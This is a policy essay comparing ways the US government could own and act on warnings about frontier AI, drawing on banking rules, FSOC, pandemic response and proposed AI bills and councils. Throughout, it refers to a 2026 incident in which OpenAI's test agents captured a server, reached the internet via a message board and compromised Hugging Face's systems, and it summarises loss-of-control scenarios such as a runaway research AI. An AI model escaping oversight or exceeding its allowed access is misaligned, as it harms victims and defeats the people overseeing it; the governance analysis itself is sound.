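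There is a reasonable case for requiring a judge's approval before an order takes effect. After the export controls of June, Anthropic may reasonably want a neutral party to check the government's evidence. Hashim also thinks the draft handles containment failures and automated AI research better than FRONTIER does. But a court that has to start from nothing is slow, and the first compromise of Hugging Face's production systems came only six days after the capture of OpenAI's server on 5 July. An order that takes effect immediately and goes before a judge soon afterwards would protect companies with less delay. The July text only partly provides for this, because it bars court challenges to provisional orders, except on constitutional grounds, until there is a final order.

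*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill after safety advocates attacked it. The company's head of federal affairs conceded that the language overriding state laws was not precise enough.

### Commerce, the NSA or the industry

All three congressional bills choose the Commerce Department, but the choice is not obvious. Commerce already has CAISI and NIST, whose staff specialise in testing and measurement. The choice also has some industry support. OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI law, published on 2 June, called for a stronger CAISI (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The department's weakness is that it also exists to promote American business. And under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would decide how to respond to a warning. The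 Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, the expert reviewing the warning, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

The NSA would be a poor owner, even though it could probably judge a dangerous hacking capability faster than any civilian office. It knows more than Commerce about how attackers work, can handle classified evidence and already has a role in federal AI work under the June executive order. But an intelligence agency can rarely explain in public why it did nothing, and the NSA uses software flaws in its own spying, so it might see a model that is good at finding them as an asset. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have given the job to the Energy Department, which has experience with both secrecy and dangerous technology from running the nuclear weapons laboratories.

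Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of owner on 14 July. His Frontier AI Standards Body would follow the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for selling in the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that, within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan on the same template.

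Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, and their co-author think an industry body could work because it can hire people the government cannot afford. Their main worry is independence, because companies that pay their own examiners resemble the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before 2008. They would have neutral funders pay for writing the standards, have AI companies pay only for shared testing tools, and give the evaluations themselves to public-interest institutions. They would also tie each company's funding to guaranteed access, so that no company could quietly withdraw its money or its access. They would decide in advance how to handle classified findings, since a body with early access to every frontier model would become a prime target for spies.

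Nguyen and colleagues also warn that nobody has built a process for turning test results into changes in how companies deploy their systems. Whether the body would own a warning depends on such a process. FINRA can fine and expel brokers because federal law backs it. As long as participation was voluntary, an AI company that disliked its results could leave. A standards body might therefore do the testing, with help from the NSA on classified threats, and a public agency that can explain its decisions to Congress could decide how to respond. Commerce fits the deciding role better than the alternatives, provided the law requires it to explain its decisions.

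### Banks and the duty to act

Lawmakers have at least once written a true duty to respond into law. In the 1980s American regulators let many failing savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the clean-up cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", a set of rules for what bank regulators must do as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what a bank would have left after paying everything it owes.

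A bank with $1 billion in total assets and $60 million in capital starts with a capital-to-assets ratio of 6%. The law uses several ratios, but this one is the simplest and is enough to show the mechanism. Each loss reduces both the bank's capital and its assets.

| Losses so far | Capital ÷ assets | Category | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6.0% | Well capitalised (5% or more) | Nothing |
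| $25 million | 35 ÷ 975 = 3.6% | Undercapitalised (below 4%) | The bank files a recovery plan, normally within 45 days, and the regulator limits its growth |
| $35 million | 25 ÷ 965 = 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised (below 3%) | The regulator imposes at least one harsher measure, such as a forced sale of shares or new directors |
| $43 million | 17 ÷ 957 = 1.8% | Critically undercapitalised (2% or less) | The regulator takes the bank out of its owners' hands within 90 days, or documents why another course is better |

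The last row is a strong act-or-explain rule. It forces a bank's regulator to make a decision, though not necessarily a good one. The regulator can keep the bank open only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees, and the FDIC insures deposits, so it pays if the decision is a mistake. The two agencies must reconsider every 90 days, and after about a year they can keep the bank open only under strict conditions. If a failure costs the insurance fund a material sum, an inspector general must report on why supervision did not prevent it.

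*Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how the rules worked during the financial crisis. Regulators' use of prompt corrective action had risen tenfold since 2008. Yet every undercapitalised bank that went through the process and then failed cost the insurance fund money, and the losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those from failed banks that had not gone through it. The GAO explained that capital is a late signal. Bad loans, weak earnings and poor management appear first, and by the time they reduce capital, it may be too late to save the bank. Regulators were allowed to act on the earlier signs but did not do so consistently. The GAO recommended that they consider adding triggers not based on capital.

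The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed the same thing more abruptly. The bank failed two days after announcing a large loss on its investments, while its official ratios still put it in the top category.

This record is better than it looks, because studies of failures leave out banks that raised new capital to stay above a capital threshold. Regulators told the GAO that the rules encouraged banks to do this and made closures more orderly. The lesson for AI is mostly about which trigger to choose. A statute that requires an agency to act at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, or at an imminent risk of them, would repeat the mistake of waiting for capital to run out. Lawmakers could use earlier triggers, such as the near-misses and control incidents defined in the October guidance. For example, if an agent takes control of a server during a test, a law could bar the developer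 from restarting the test until the agency replies, and require the agency to reply within five days.

But a bank's capital is calculated from accounts that follow legal rules, and AI has no equivalent number. Nguyen and colleagues describe a field without a settled science of assessment, in which benchmarks stop distinguishing between models and nobody reports the uncertainty in results. A mandatory trigger based on a poor measurement could force a regulator to stop the wrong model. In the early years, it would be safer to require the agency to reply but let it decide what the reply should be.

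### Lead departments in the pandemic

A lead agency chosen in advance can still lose the lead during a crisis, as happened in the US response to COVID-19. The Department of Health and Human Services led the federal response at first, as planned. On 19 March 2020 the lead passed to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had been supporting the health department and normally deals with hurricanes and floods. By then the most urgent work included finding and moving ventilators, masks and gloves, and FEMA had more experience of logistics. Three weeks earlier, Vice President Pence had replaced the health secretary as chair of the White House task force, so both the chair and the lead agency changed within a month. In January 2022 the GAO put the health department's leadership of public health emergencies on its list of high-risk government activities, citing weaknesses that had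 persisted for more than a decade.

A more specific danger is that the lead agency becomes a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. This happened with the CDC's test kits. One of the kit's three components gave unreliable results in many public health laboratories, and a later CDC analysis found both contamination and a design fault. Faulty first batches are fairly common, but in this case there was no second supplier. The WHO had published a German test design in January, and some American laboratories could make their own tests, but they had to wait most of February for the FDA's permission to use them.

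The British government makes one lead department responsible for each major risk, and for pandemics this was the health department. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found this model unsuitable for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect schools, borders, care homes and the economy at once. It recommended abolishing the model for such emergencies and having the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, lead the preparations and check those of other departments. In its January 2025 reply, the government accepted a stronger role for the Cabinet Office but kept lead departments, arguing that each has the expertise and working relationships for its own risks.

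Both sides have a point, and for AI the answer depends on the agency's job. If an AI system disabled hospitals and power stations, the Commerce Department could not run the response, just as a health department could not run schools. Acting on an early warning is a narrower job. It usually means making one of a few companies stop, test or repair something, and an agency with power over those companies can do that without commanding the rest of the government.

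### Landau's case for duplication

The main objection to any single owner is that one error can defeat an administration with a single channel for everything, however tidy the arrangement. The political scientist Martin Landau made this argument long before these events in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), where he attacked the habit of treating overlap between government agencies as waste. He pointed out that engineers duplicate parts on purpose. A car with two separate braking circuits can stop when one of them fails, and a reliable system can consist of unreliable parts as long as they do not all fail together.

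The arithmetic strongly supports Landau. If one body has a 10% chance of missing a real warning, three bodies whose mistakes are independent will all miss it only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). With *n* such bodies, each with a chance *p* of a miss, the chance that all of them miss is *pⁿ*, which shrinks very fast as *n* grows. The CDC's test is the sort of case he had in mind.

Adding agencies reduces the chance of a miss only if their mistakes are independent. Three agencies that read the same misleading report from the same company will probably make the same mistake, so the chance of a miss stays near 10%. Unlike brakes, people also know when they have backups. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards can reduce safety if each one relies on the others to respond. The dozen residents who shared the stairwell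 with the damp ceiling were in the same position, since each could leave it to the others to act.

Duplication also increases false alarms. Suppose three bodies can each halt a model, and each has an independent 5% chance of halting a harmless one. The chance that at least one will halt it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. That rate would be hard on a company that has to switch off its main product after a false alarm.

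Watching and deciding are separate jobs, and Landau's argument applies much better to watching. Several bodies can watch, using different methods and sources, and send what they find to one body that must decide. The July text of the FRONTIER Act roughly follows this arrangement. Evaluators, developers and members of the public can all send in reports, and state attorneys general can sign up to receive copies. But only the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill bars any other official, "including the President", from doing so on that ground.

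This answers only part of Landau's objection, because the one who decides can also fail. In February 2020 the country had other laboratories, but the decision to let them work came late. Banking law has a remedy for this too. The FDIC can recommend that a bank's main regulator take enforcement action. If the regulator neither does so within 60 days nor offers an acceptable plan, the FDIC can take the action itself when the danger is serious enough. The main regulator is still responsible for the problem, but it loses exclusive control if it fails to act. The remedy causes friction. Inspectors general from the Treasury and the FDIC found in 2010 that Washington Mutual's main regulator had resisted the FDIC's requests for more access to the bank before it failed in September 2008. Even so, a backup of this kind seems a better answer to Landau than giving several agencies equal powers from the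 start. The July FRONTIER Act has no such backup, so if the Secretary ignored an evaluator's referral, the evaluator would have to rely on Congress to notice.

### July 2026 with a regulator in place

The July FRONTIER Act does well on receiving warnings, since developers who fail to report face fines of up to $1 million a day. It only partly covers assessment, because it requires a review but sets no deadline. It provides power to act on extreme dangers but little on smaller ones, and it hardly requires anyone to explain inaction. As a statute, it would outlast a president more easily than the Force would, but without its own budget, the Under Secretary's office could survive in name only.

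If the bill had applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, it would probably not have led to a report on 27 June. The bill does not define "loss of control", and on-call staff who saw no need to stop the run could hardly have held a reasonable belief that they had lost control of it. The capture of the server on 5 July is a much stronger case for a report. The 72 hours would have ended on 8 July, the day after OpenAI resumed testing and the same day agents got back onto the internet. An Under Secretary who read the report that afternoon would have had three days before the first compromise of Hugging Face's production systems.

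The Under Secretary could have called OpenAI and ordered a new outside assessment. But the Secretary could have stopped the test only by finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and a captured test server would not have appeared to pose that risk. Hugging Face's report, from about 16 July, would have come in through the public channel, because Hugging Face was the victim and not the model's developer. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and so would not have had to review the report most likely to identify the attacker once it was compared with OpenAI's.

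SAFE's evaluators might have done better if their work inside OpenAI had included security tests of unreleased models, since they could have found the message board in June. MONITOR's licence would not have applied, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that was mainly responsible.

The July FRONTIER Act offers more than the Force does for tracking the doubling trend. Every three months, large developers would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The time horizons METR measures take slightly longer than that to double. The largest developers would also face an outside assessment at least every six months, a period in which time horizons grow to just over three times their length. Evaluators would have to report within seven days if new capabilities overturned an earlier finding. But each report would cover only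 one company, and nobody has the job of combining them. METR could not report the trend through the channel open to the public, because that channel accepts only critical safety incidents.

Of the three bills, only SAFE gives a regulator a specific way to respond to a trend, by letting CAISI make companies limit the growth of capabilities. But most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. At the current rate, models' horizons would double five times in that period, so CAISI would first use the power on models with horizons about 32 times as long as those Congress had in mind when it voted.

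## A standing council modelled on financial stability councils

A lead agency knows only what companies must report to it and what its own staff can find out, and much of the evidence about AI is held by others. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says that CISA, the Treasury and the NSA share the job of setting up classified tests of AI models under the June executive order, and that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* also lists the budget office and the vice president's office, which has no formal assignment but usually takes part. Intelligence agencies may know what Chinese developers have built, while the police hear from the victims of break-ins. For four days in July 2026, Hugging Face knew about an attack, but nobody had connected it to the agents responsible, which OpenAI was running.

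A standing council would bring the heads of such bodies together at fixed times to share what they know. At present, even a request for coordination has to go to more than one official. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds sent theirs to both Clayton, chair of the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science policy office, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

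### Easterly's weekly council

Jen Easterly set out the most specific version in an August 2026 essay, which appeared in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. The federal government would convene a weekly "AI risks council" of technical leaders from the frontier developers and the government's top intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including intelligence about foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signals is, and what the government should do now if it were true.

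Each meeting would produce a classified assessment containing the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the main gaps in knowledge and concrete steps to reduce the risks. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for what happens next. This official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response and raise the gravest risks with the president.

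Easterly argues that none of this needs a new agency or statute. Her model is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA built while she ran the agency. Through it, competing technology companies shared threat information with the government and planned defences together. She concedes that it was imperfect and lacked the "cadence and consequence" she wants for AI.

Asking for the most dangerous explanation is meant to stop officials from dismissing each odd event on its own. But a council that looks for an alarming scenario every week will find one every week, and after a few months of false alarms the official who reads them may start to skim. Easterly's requirement to include the evidence against each scenario helps, but ranking the scenarios and noting what has changed since the previous week would help more.

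The companies' seats are harder to judge. Their engineers know the most about the systems, but each would be helping to assess their own employer's product in front of competitors. OpenAI might have told a regulator in confidence that its agents had captured a server, but it would have been more reluctant to tell Anthropic.

### A board for the whole world

Three years earlier, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, had proposed a similar international body, the Geotechnology Stability Board, in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, in which central banks, finance ministries and regulators from many countries look for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinate the response. The new board would pool expertise, try to prevent or contain AI crises, and deal directly with the largest technology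 companies, much as financial authorities deal with the largest banks.

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted their board to have more power than the Financial Stability Board, which cannot direct anybody because its members have no legal obligation to follow its decisions. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous open-source model, their board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. But they also wrote that states should keep a final veto over policy, so it is unclear what would happen if a government refused. A takedown order may also come too late, since people can copy a model within hours. Bremmer and Suleyman noted that Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut.

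No government has created the board. Their follow-up paper, *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (December 2023), kept their principles for regulation but did not mention the board. Their proposal for a scientific panel to establish the facts about AI has made more progress. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts, which can assess a danger but cannot order anyone to deal with it.

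### How FSOC works

The closest American precedent is the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which Congress created in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act to fill the gap in responsibility that the 2008 crisis had exposed. The Treasury secretary chairs the council. The other nine voting members are the heads of eight federal regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and an independent insurance expert. Five more members attend without a vote. The council must meet at least once a quarter. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) gives a full account of the council's structure and record.

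Its statutory purposes are to identify risks to financial stability, end the expectation that the government will rescue large firms, and respond to emerging threats. But it is not a regulator and mostly has to work through its members. If it finds that a financial activity is dangerous, it can formally recommend new rules to the agency responsible. Under an act-or-explain rule, the agency must then adopt them or something similar, or explain in writing to the council, but not to the public, within 90 days why it will not. If no agency has the authority to act, the council can only ask Congress for a law.

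The council's strongest power is to designate a nonbank financial company as one whose failure would threaten the financial system, which places the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members, or seven out of ten, including the Treasury secretary.

That voting rule makes a false alarm very unlikely, but it also makes the council likely to miss real dangers. A designation needs the votes of the chair and at least six of the other nine members. If each member independently has an 80% chance of recognising a real threat, the chance of getting those six is about 91%, and the chance of getting both them and the chair is about 73%, so the council is less likely to act than its chair would be alone. If the evidence is vaguer, as it usually is for early warnings, and each member has only a 60% chance of being convinced, the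 council's chance of acting falls to 29%. Real members talk to each other, which could move these figures in either direction, but persuading the other nine does not help if the chair disagrees.

### Four designations and one recommendation

FSOC used its formal power to recommend rules only once in its first 15 years. In 2012 the SEC's chair wanted to reform money market funds, which investors treat almost like bank accounts and which had suffered a run in 2008. A majority of the SEC's commissioners would not vote for it. FSOC published proposed recommendations that November, reportedly at the chair's request, and the SEC adopted its own reforms in 2014. The council never made its recommendations final, so the SEC never faced the 90-day deadline to respond. Even so, the pressure seems to have helped get the SEC to act.

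Designation has a worse record.

| Company | Designated | Released | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote, after the company shed $272 billion in assets |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote, six to three |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote, although the company's assets had grown |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

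GE Capital is the success on this list. It cut its short-term funding by 86% and reorganised, and it had a reason to, since shrinking was the way out of designation. For the other three, the argument that the danger had passed was weaker or never made.

MetLife, an insurer, challenged its designation in court. A federal judge ruled the designation arbitrary, mainly because FSOC had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress and had ignored what designation would cost the company. The government appealed, but the first Trump administration dropped the appeal. A court could require the same assessments from an AI council that singled out a developer, but the likelihood of harm would be harder to estimate. Insurers have long records of losses from which to estimate the chance of distress, while no such records exist for AI systems escaping their developers' control.

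AIG's release divided the council. The heads of the FDIC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency voted against it, and the SEC's chair was recused, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Another SIFI designation falls* (2017). Gelzinis (2017), writing for the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, pointed out that AIG still had $500 billion in assets, down from $549 billion when FSOC designated it, and served 87% of the 500 largest American companies. One statement in FSOC's *Views of Financial Stability Oversight Council Members* argued that AIG shared little with the company of 2007 except its name, and that markets' exposure to it had fallen substantially since 2013. The legal scholar Jeremy Kress argued in *The Last SIFI* that Prudential's release was unlawful as well as unwise. Outsiders cannot easily settle either dispute, because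 FSOC blacked out much of its published reasoning.

Even when the council did commit itself by designating companies, the Federal Reserve was supposed to follow up and did not. It proposed special rules for those companies but never finished them, and the last company has since left the list.

### A text box on page 38

FSOC warned about rising interest rates in a box on page 38 of its 2022 annual report. Higher rates reduce the market value of bonds a bank already owns. This contributed to three of the four largest bank failures in American history the following spring, beginning with Silicon Valley Bank. The Congressional Research Service notes that regulators took no public action between the warning and the failures.

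The council had identified the right danger, but its annual reports run to hundreds of pages, repeat many of the same topics and mostly advise the agencies to keep monitoring or continue their existing work. A reader in December 2022 could not have told from the report that this risk was the urgent one. The Federal Reserve supervisors responsible for Silicon Valley Bank knew much more about it. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, and the Fed's review in April 2023 concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. FSOC's member agencies had both the general warning and the detailed evidence, but the council did not turn them into a decision.

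FSOC's defenders can point out that it costs very little. Its members approved a budget of $9.3 million for fiscal year 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026). It gets regulators to talk regularly and gives them a place to meet in a crisis, and some risks may have shrunk because its members discussed them early. Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury secretary in 2019, saw it as good news that no companies were still designated, because he thought designation had encouraged them to reduce their risks. GE Capital's case supports that view, though Prudential's does not.

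Critics disagree about what is wrong with FSOC. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, objects that singling out individual firms makes finance less competitive, and wants the council to look at risky activities across the market. The council adopted that approach in 2019, but the Congressional Research Service records that almost no rules on such activities have followed. It also describes the opposite complaint, that policymaking by consensus is slow and settles on whatever the most reluctant member will accept. Since 2020, smaller groups of regulators have worked outside FSOC on several risks where it was supposed to coordinate the response, including those from stablecoins, a type of digital currency. This is probably the strongest evidence against the design, because it comes from the members' own behaviour.

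### FSOC turns towards growth, and towards AI

Since 2025 the council has become more reluctant to intervene. At its September 2025 meeting, a Treasury official told members that the study of financial stability had focused too much on building "the perfect levee", according to the minutes (FSOC, 2025). That month the council disbanded two climate risk committees set up under the previous Treasury secretary. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose new guidance on designation. Under the proposal, the council would designate a company only if tackling the risky activity had failed or could not work, and only after weighing costs and benefits, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The company or its regulators would generally get 180 days to fix the problem first, according to FindKnowDo's *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*.

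Each of these steps has reasonable arguments behind it, including the MetLife ruling. Together, the steps would hold up a warning that can move within days for about half a year, and then require the support of seven officials. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* quotes one of those officials, Jonathan Gould, who regulates national banks and previously worked on MetLife's lawsuit as a private attorney.

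The council has also started work on AI. In December 2025 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a series of meetings with banks, technology firms and regulators. The U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* describes their purpose as finding the most valuable uses of AI and ways to expand them safely. Risks to financial stability are on the agenda, but the aim is mainly to promote the technology.

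Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, want to give FSOC a firmer duty. Warner called for immediate action when they introduced their first bill on the subject, according to his office's *Warner, Kennedy Introduce Legislation to Require Financial Regulators to Respond* (2023). They introduced the current version, the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), more than two and a half years later, on 6 August 2026. It would give FSOC 180 days to report on AI threats to financial stability, such as market manipulation and autonomous agents, and require it to run exercises with private firms to practise for an AI-driven disruption. Member agencies should then carry out FSOC's recommendations through their existing procedures, according to PRIA's summary of the bill, *FAIRR Act*.

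This would give AI warnings about risks to the financial system a clear recipient, but it would do little for other kinds. A model that helps somebody design a pathogen, or breaks into a software company, falls within FSOC's remit only if the financial system is at risk.

### The Biodefense Steering Committee

Pandemic planning has also involved a council, the Biodefense Steering Committee, which President Trump created in September 2018. The health secretary chaired it, and its members were the heads of the departments that deal with biological threats, including health, defence, agriculture and homeland security. It was to carry out a new national strategy covering natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks, and to find gaps between the departments' programmes.

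On 19 February 2020, almost three weeks after the WHO's emergency declaration, the GAO published a review of this arrangement. It found that the departments had no clear, detailed process for making joint decisions. For instance, they had not settled how to shift resources from one department's priorities to another's, or who could enforce such a decision.

The committee appears to have played almost no part in the response. Alex Azar already chaired it when he became the first chair of the Coronavirus Task Force. The White House created the task force even though the committee was a standing council that included most of the departments he needed.

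The committee was only 16 months old, and its founders had designed it to improve a strategy over years, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed emergency service. But people need to turn to a council for early warnings when a warning arrives, and they did not turn to this one. President Biden's biodefence plan of October 2022 moved the coordination into the White House, under the national security adviser, which is close to the place Easterly has chosen for her accountable official.

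### Ten signatures or one

A common complaint about councils is that they spread responsibility when they are meant to assign it. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) tries to prevent this by requiring each of its ten voting members, every year, either to sign a statement that the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability, or to say what more they should do. This is meant to make each member answerable, but it is easy to sign when nine others are signing the same statement, and a member who refuses has to explain why to colleagues and to Congress. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, most of the blame fell on its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, and hardly any on FSOC, whose report had mentioned the danger.

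The complaint is less accurate about designation. The Treasury secretary has a veto there and sets the agenda, so if the council fails to designate a dangerous company, it is fairly clear whom to ask for an explanation. But this also makes ten agencies' judgement depend on one politician's priorities. FSOC's interest in climate risk, for example, came and went with the Treasury secretaries. Easterly's council would have the same weakness, and experts may report fewer unwelcome results to an official who directs them. Signs of political dependence have already appeared at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

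Easterly's proposal to name a single official answers the complaint that everyone involved can leave the next step to somebody else, but naming an official may not be enough. Her main example is the evidence that the government failed to put together before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Yet the White House already had a standing group on terrorism in 2001, made up of officials from the main security agencies and run by a senior official, Richard Clarke. On 5 July, Clarke gathered domestic agencies, including those responsible for aviation and immigration, to discuss the threat. The 9/11 Commission later found that the domestic agencies never mobilised because they had no direction or plan. Five days after Clarke's meeting, an FBI agent in Phoenix sent headquarters a memo about suspicious students at flight schools, but it did not reach Clarke's group.

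So an accountable person with a regular meeting can still fail in two ways. Members may not raise the important item, often because their organisations have not passed it up to them, and agencies may leave the meeting without instructions they must follow. Easterly partly addresses the second problem by letting the official she proposes order tests and convene an emergency response, but she does not say what would oblige a company to report bad news.

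Her plan also doesn't require anyone to respond to the assessments. The official would be "accountable", but apparently only to the president, and the assessments would be secret. A small addition could fix much of this without publishing anything. Within a week of each assessment, the official could record who will take each recommended step and by when, or why nobody will, and send a copy to the congressional intelligence committees, which can read classified papers. This would work only if the committees read it, and the committees that oversee FSOC have not always held even the annual hearings that the law requires.

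### The council and the two sample warnings

Easterly's council would do well on assessment, since it would have to judge new evidence every week. It is weaker on receipt, because developers would attend voluntarily. It could not stop a company's test without help from an agency with the legal power to do so, and a new president could cancel the meetings. A statute can make a council more durable. FSOC, which was created by statute, has existed since 2010, is funded by a levy on large banks, and has survived several attempts in Congress to cut its funding or powers, though it has done less and less over time.

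A weekly meeting schedule fits the dates of the incident warning surprisingly well. The capture of OpenAI's server came to light on a Sunday, and the first compromise of Hugging Face's production systems followed on the Saturday, so the council would have met once in between, whatever its meeting day. A Monday meeting would even have come before OpenAI resumed testing on the Tuesday. But OpenAI's delegate could have reported only what they had been told, and at that point the company's incident leaders did not know about the message board. The Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2026), a research group, warned after the attack that what policymakers see may be only "the tip of the iceberg".

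The council might have been more useful after 16 July, once Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face would not have had a seat, because Easterly's list covers frontier developers, but a security official could have described the attack to the council and asked each developer to check its own systems. If the council had met on Friday 17 July, OpenAI might have found its agents over the weekend instead of on Monday. Secrecy would then have been an obstacle, because officials would have had to remove classified details before warning other possible victims.

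A council would handle the trend warning better than any of the designs so far. Easterly would have members examine new capabilities as well as incidents, and they could compare METR's measurements with developers' private results and intelligence from abroad, which no single company or agency can do. But at the rate METR measured, time horizons grow by only about 4.5% between weekly meetings, an increase that will rarely look like a reason to act before the next one. Over a quarter, the interval at which FSOC must meet, they grow by about 78%. A council that met weekly for incidents would need a separate quarterly session for trends, at which members compared the latest figures with those of a year earlier and the official had to record a decision.

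## A statutory AI emergency preparedness office

Congress would create a preparedness office with a small permanent staff to study how AI emergencies might unfold, write and rehearse response plans, keep the plans and their contact details current, and alert the officials who can act. Members of a council return to their own agencies after each meeting, so someone else has to do this work full-time. The office would also set triggers in advance, meaning observations that start a planned response without a new debate about whether the situation is serious enough.

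Such an office has no power to give orders. It can help only if senior officials listen to it and it still has staff when the emergency comes. The US government's pandemic office had no staff left within three years of the law that created it.

### Three emergencies imagined in 2024

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, proposed the office after working through three imagined emergencies. In the first, a company delegates most of its AI research to its own AI system, progress becomes too fast for the staff to follow, and the company loses control of the system. In the second, a foreign power steals the weights of an equally powerful model, probably with an insider's help, while the developer is holding the model back to build better safeguards. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within months somebody finds a cheap way around the safeguards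 that had stopped the model from helping to make biological weapons.

Nobody can recall stolen or published weights, so almost all the useful work on those two emergencies happens beforehand. A runaway research system leaves slightly more time. Wasil and colleagues would have the government halt the system's development, secure its weights and convene AI and security experts within 48 hours of detecting the danger. Officials could hardly do this in time unless they had already decided who would do what.

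The paper looks for gaps in detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials and responding to it. At the time, an executive order from President Biden required developers to report the results of their safety tests, but not dangerous abilities that engineers noticed outside a formal test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so developers no longer had to report test results either. Escalation could fail because a junior official with a worrying report might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. In the scenario of the runaway research system, some of the company's employees are alarmed but don't know which part of the government to contact. The gap in response was that officials had only recently begun to consider many of these risks, and the National Preparedness Report did not cover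 AI.

The worry about escalation has the most historical support. Neither the FBI's Phoenix memo in 2001 nor news of OpenAI's message board in 2026 reached the people in charge in time.

Wasil and colleagues want the office to forecast dangerous capabilities, talk regularly to frontier developers, write emergency plans, and alert the president and the national security advisers. A plan could be as simple as a flowchart with the first actions to take and the names of the people to call. They also want government officials to interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly, and they want a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. They don't say whether Congress or the president should create the office, but their model for it, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, was created by statute.

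Officials might rehearse the wrong emergency. Wasil and colleagues concede that their detailed story of an AI takeover is quite unlikely, and none of their three scenarios exactly matches the Hugging Face intrusion. A drill may still be worth holding, because people who have practised reaching the right person at a developer on a Sunday can do it again in an emergency that nobody imagined.

### Triggers, and who would act on them

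A year later, researchers at the RAND Corporation studied cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). They found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to such a failure or on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold at which an incident should start an emergency response. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA has since defined a control incident, but its severity scale is still to come.

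Somani and colleagues recommend shared detection criteria, escalation procedures that developers rehearse, mandatory reporting, and whistleblower protections. They divide these tasks among developers, governments, and AI safety institutes. Someone would still have to check that these measures work together, which would be a preparedness office's job.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a detailed way to do that checking. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find conflicts, such as a developer relying on its cloud provider to cut off a runaway agent while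 the provider planned to wait for the developer's instructions. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met.

Mengesha expects resistance, because a company that writes down its triggers gives up freedom it may want later and bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit. If the triggers are badly chosen, false alarms reduce credibility and missed warnings let harm grow. Without steady funding, a system of live indicators becomes a series of periodic check-ins that provide no warning.

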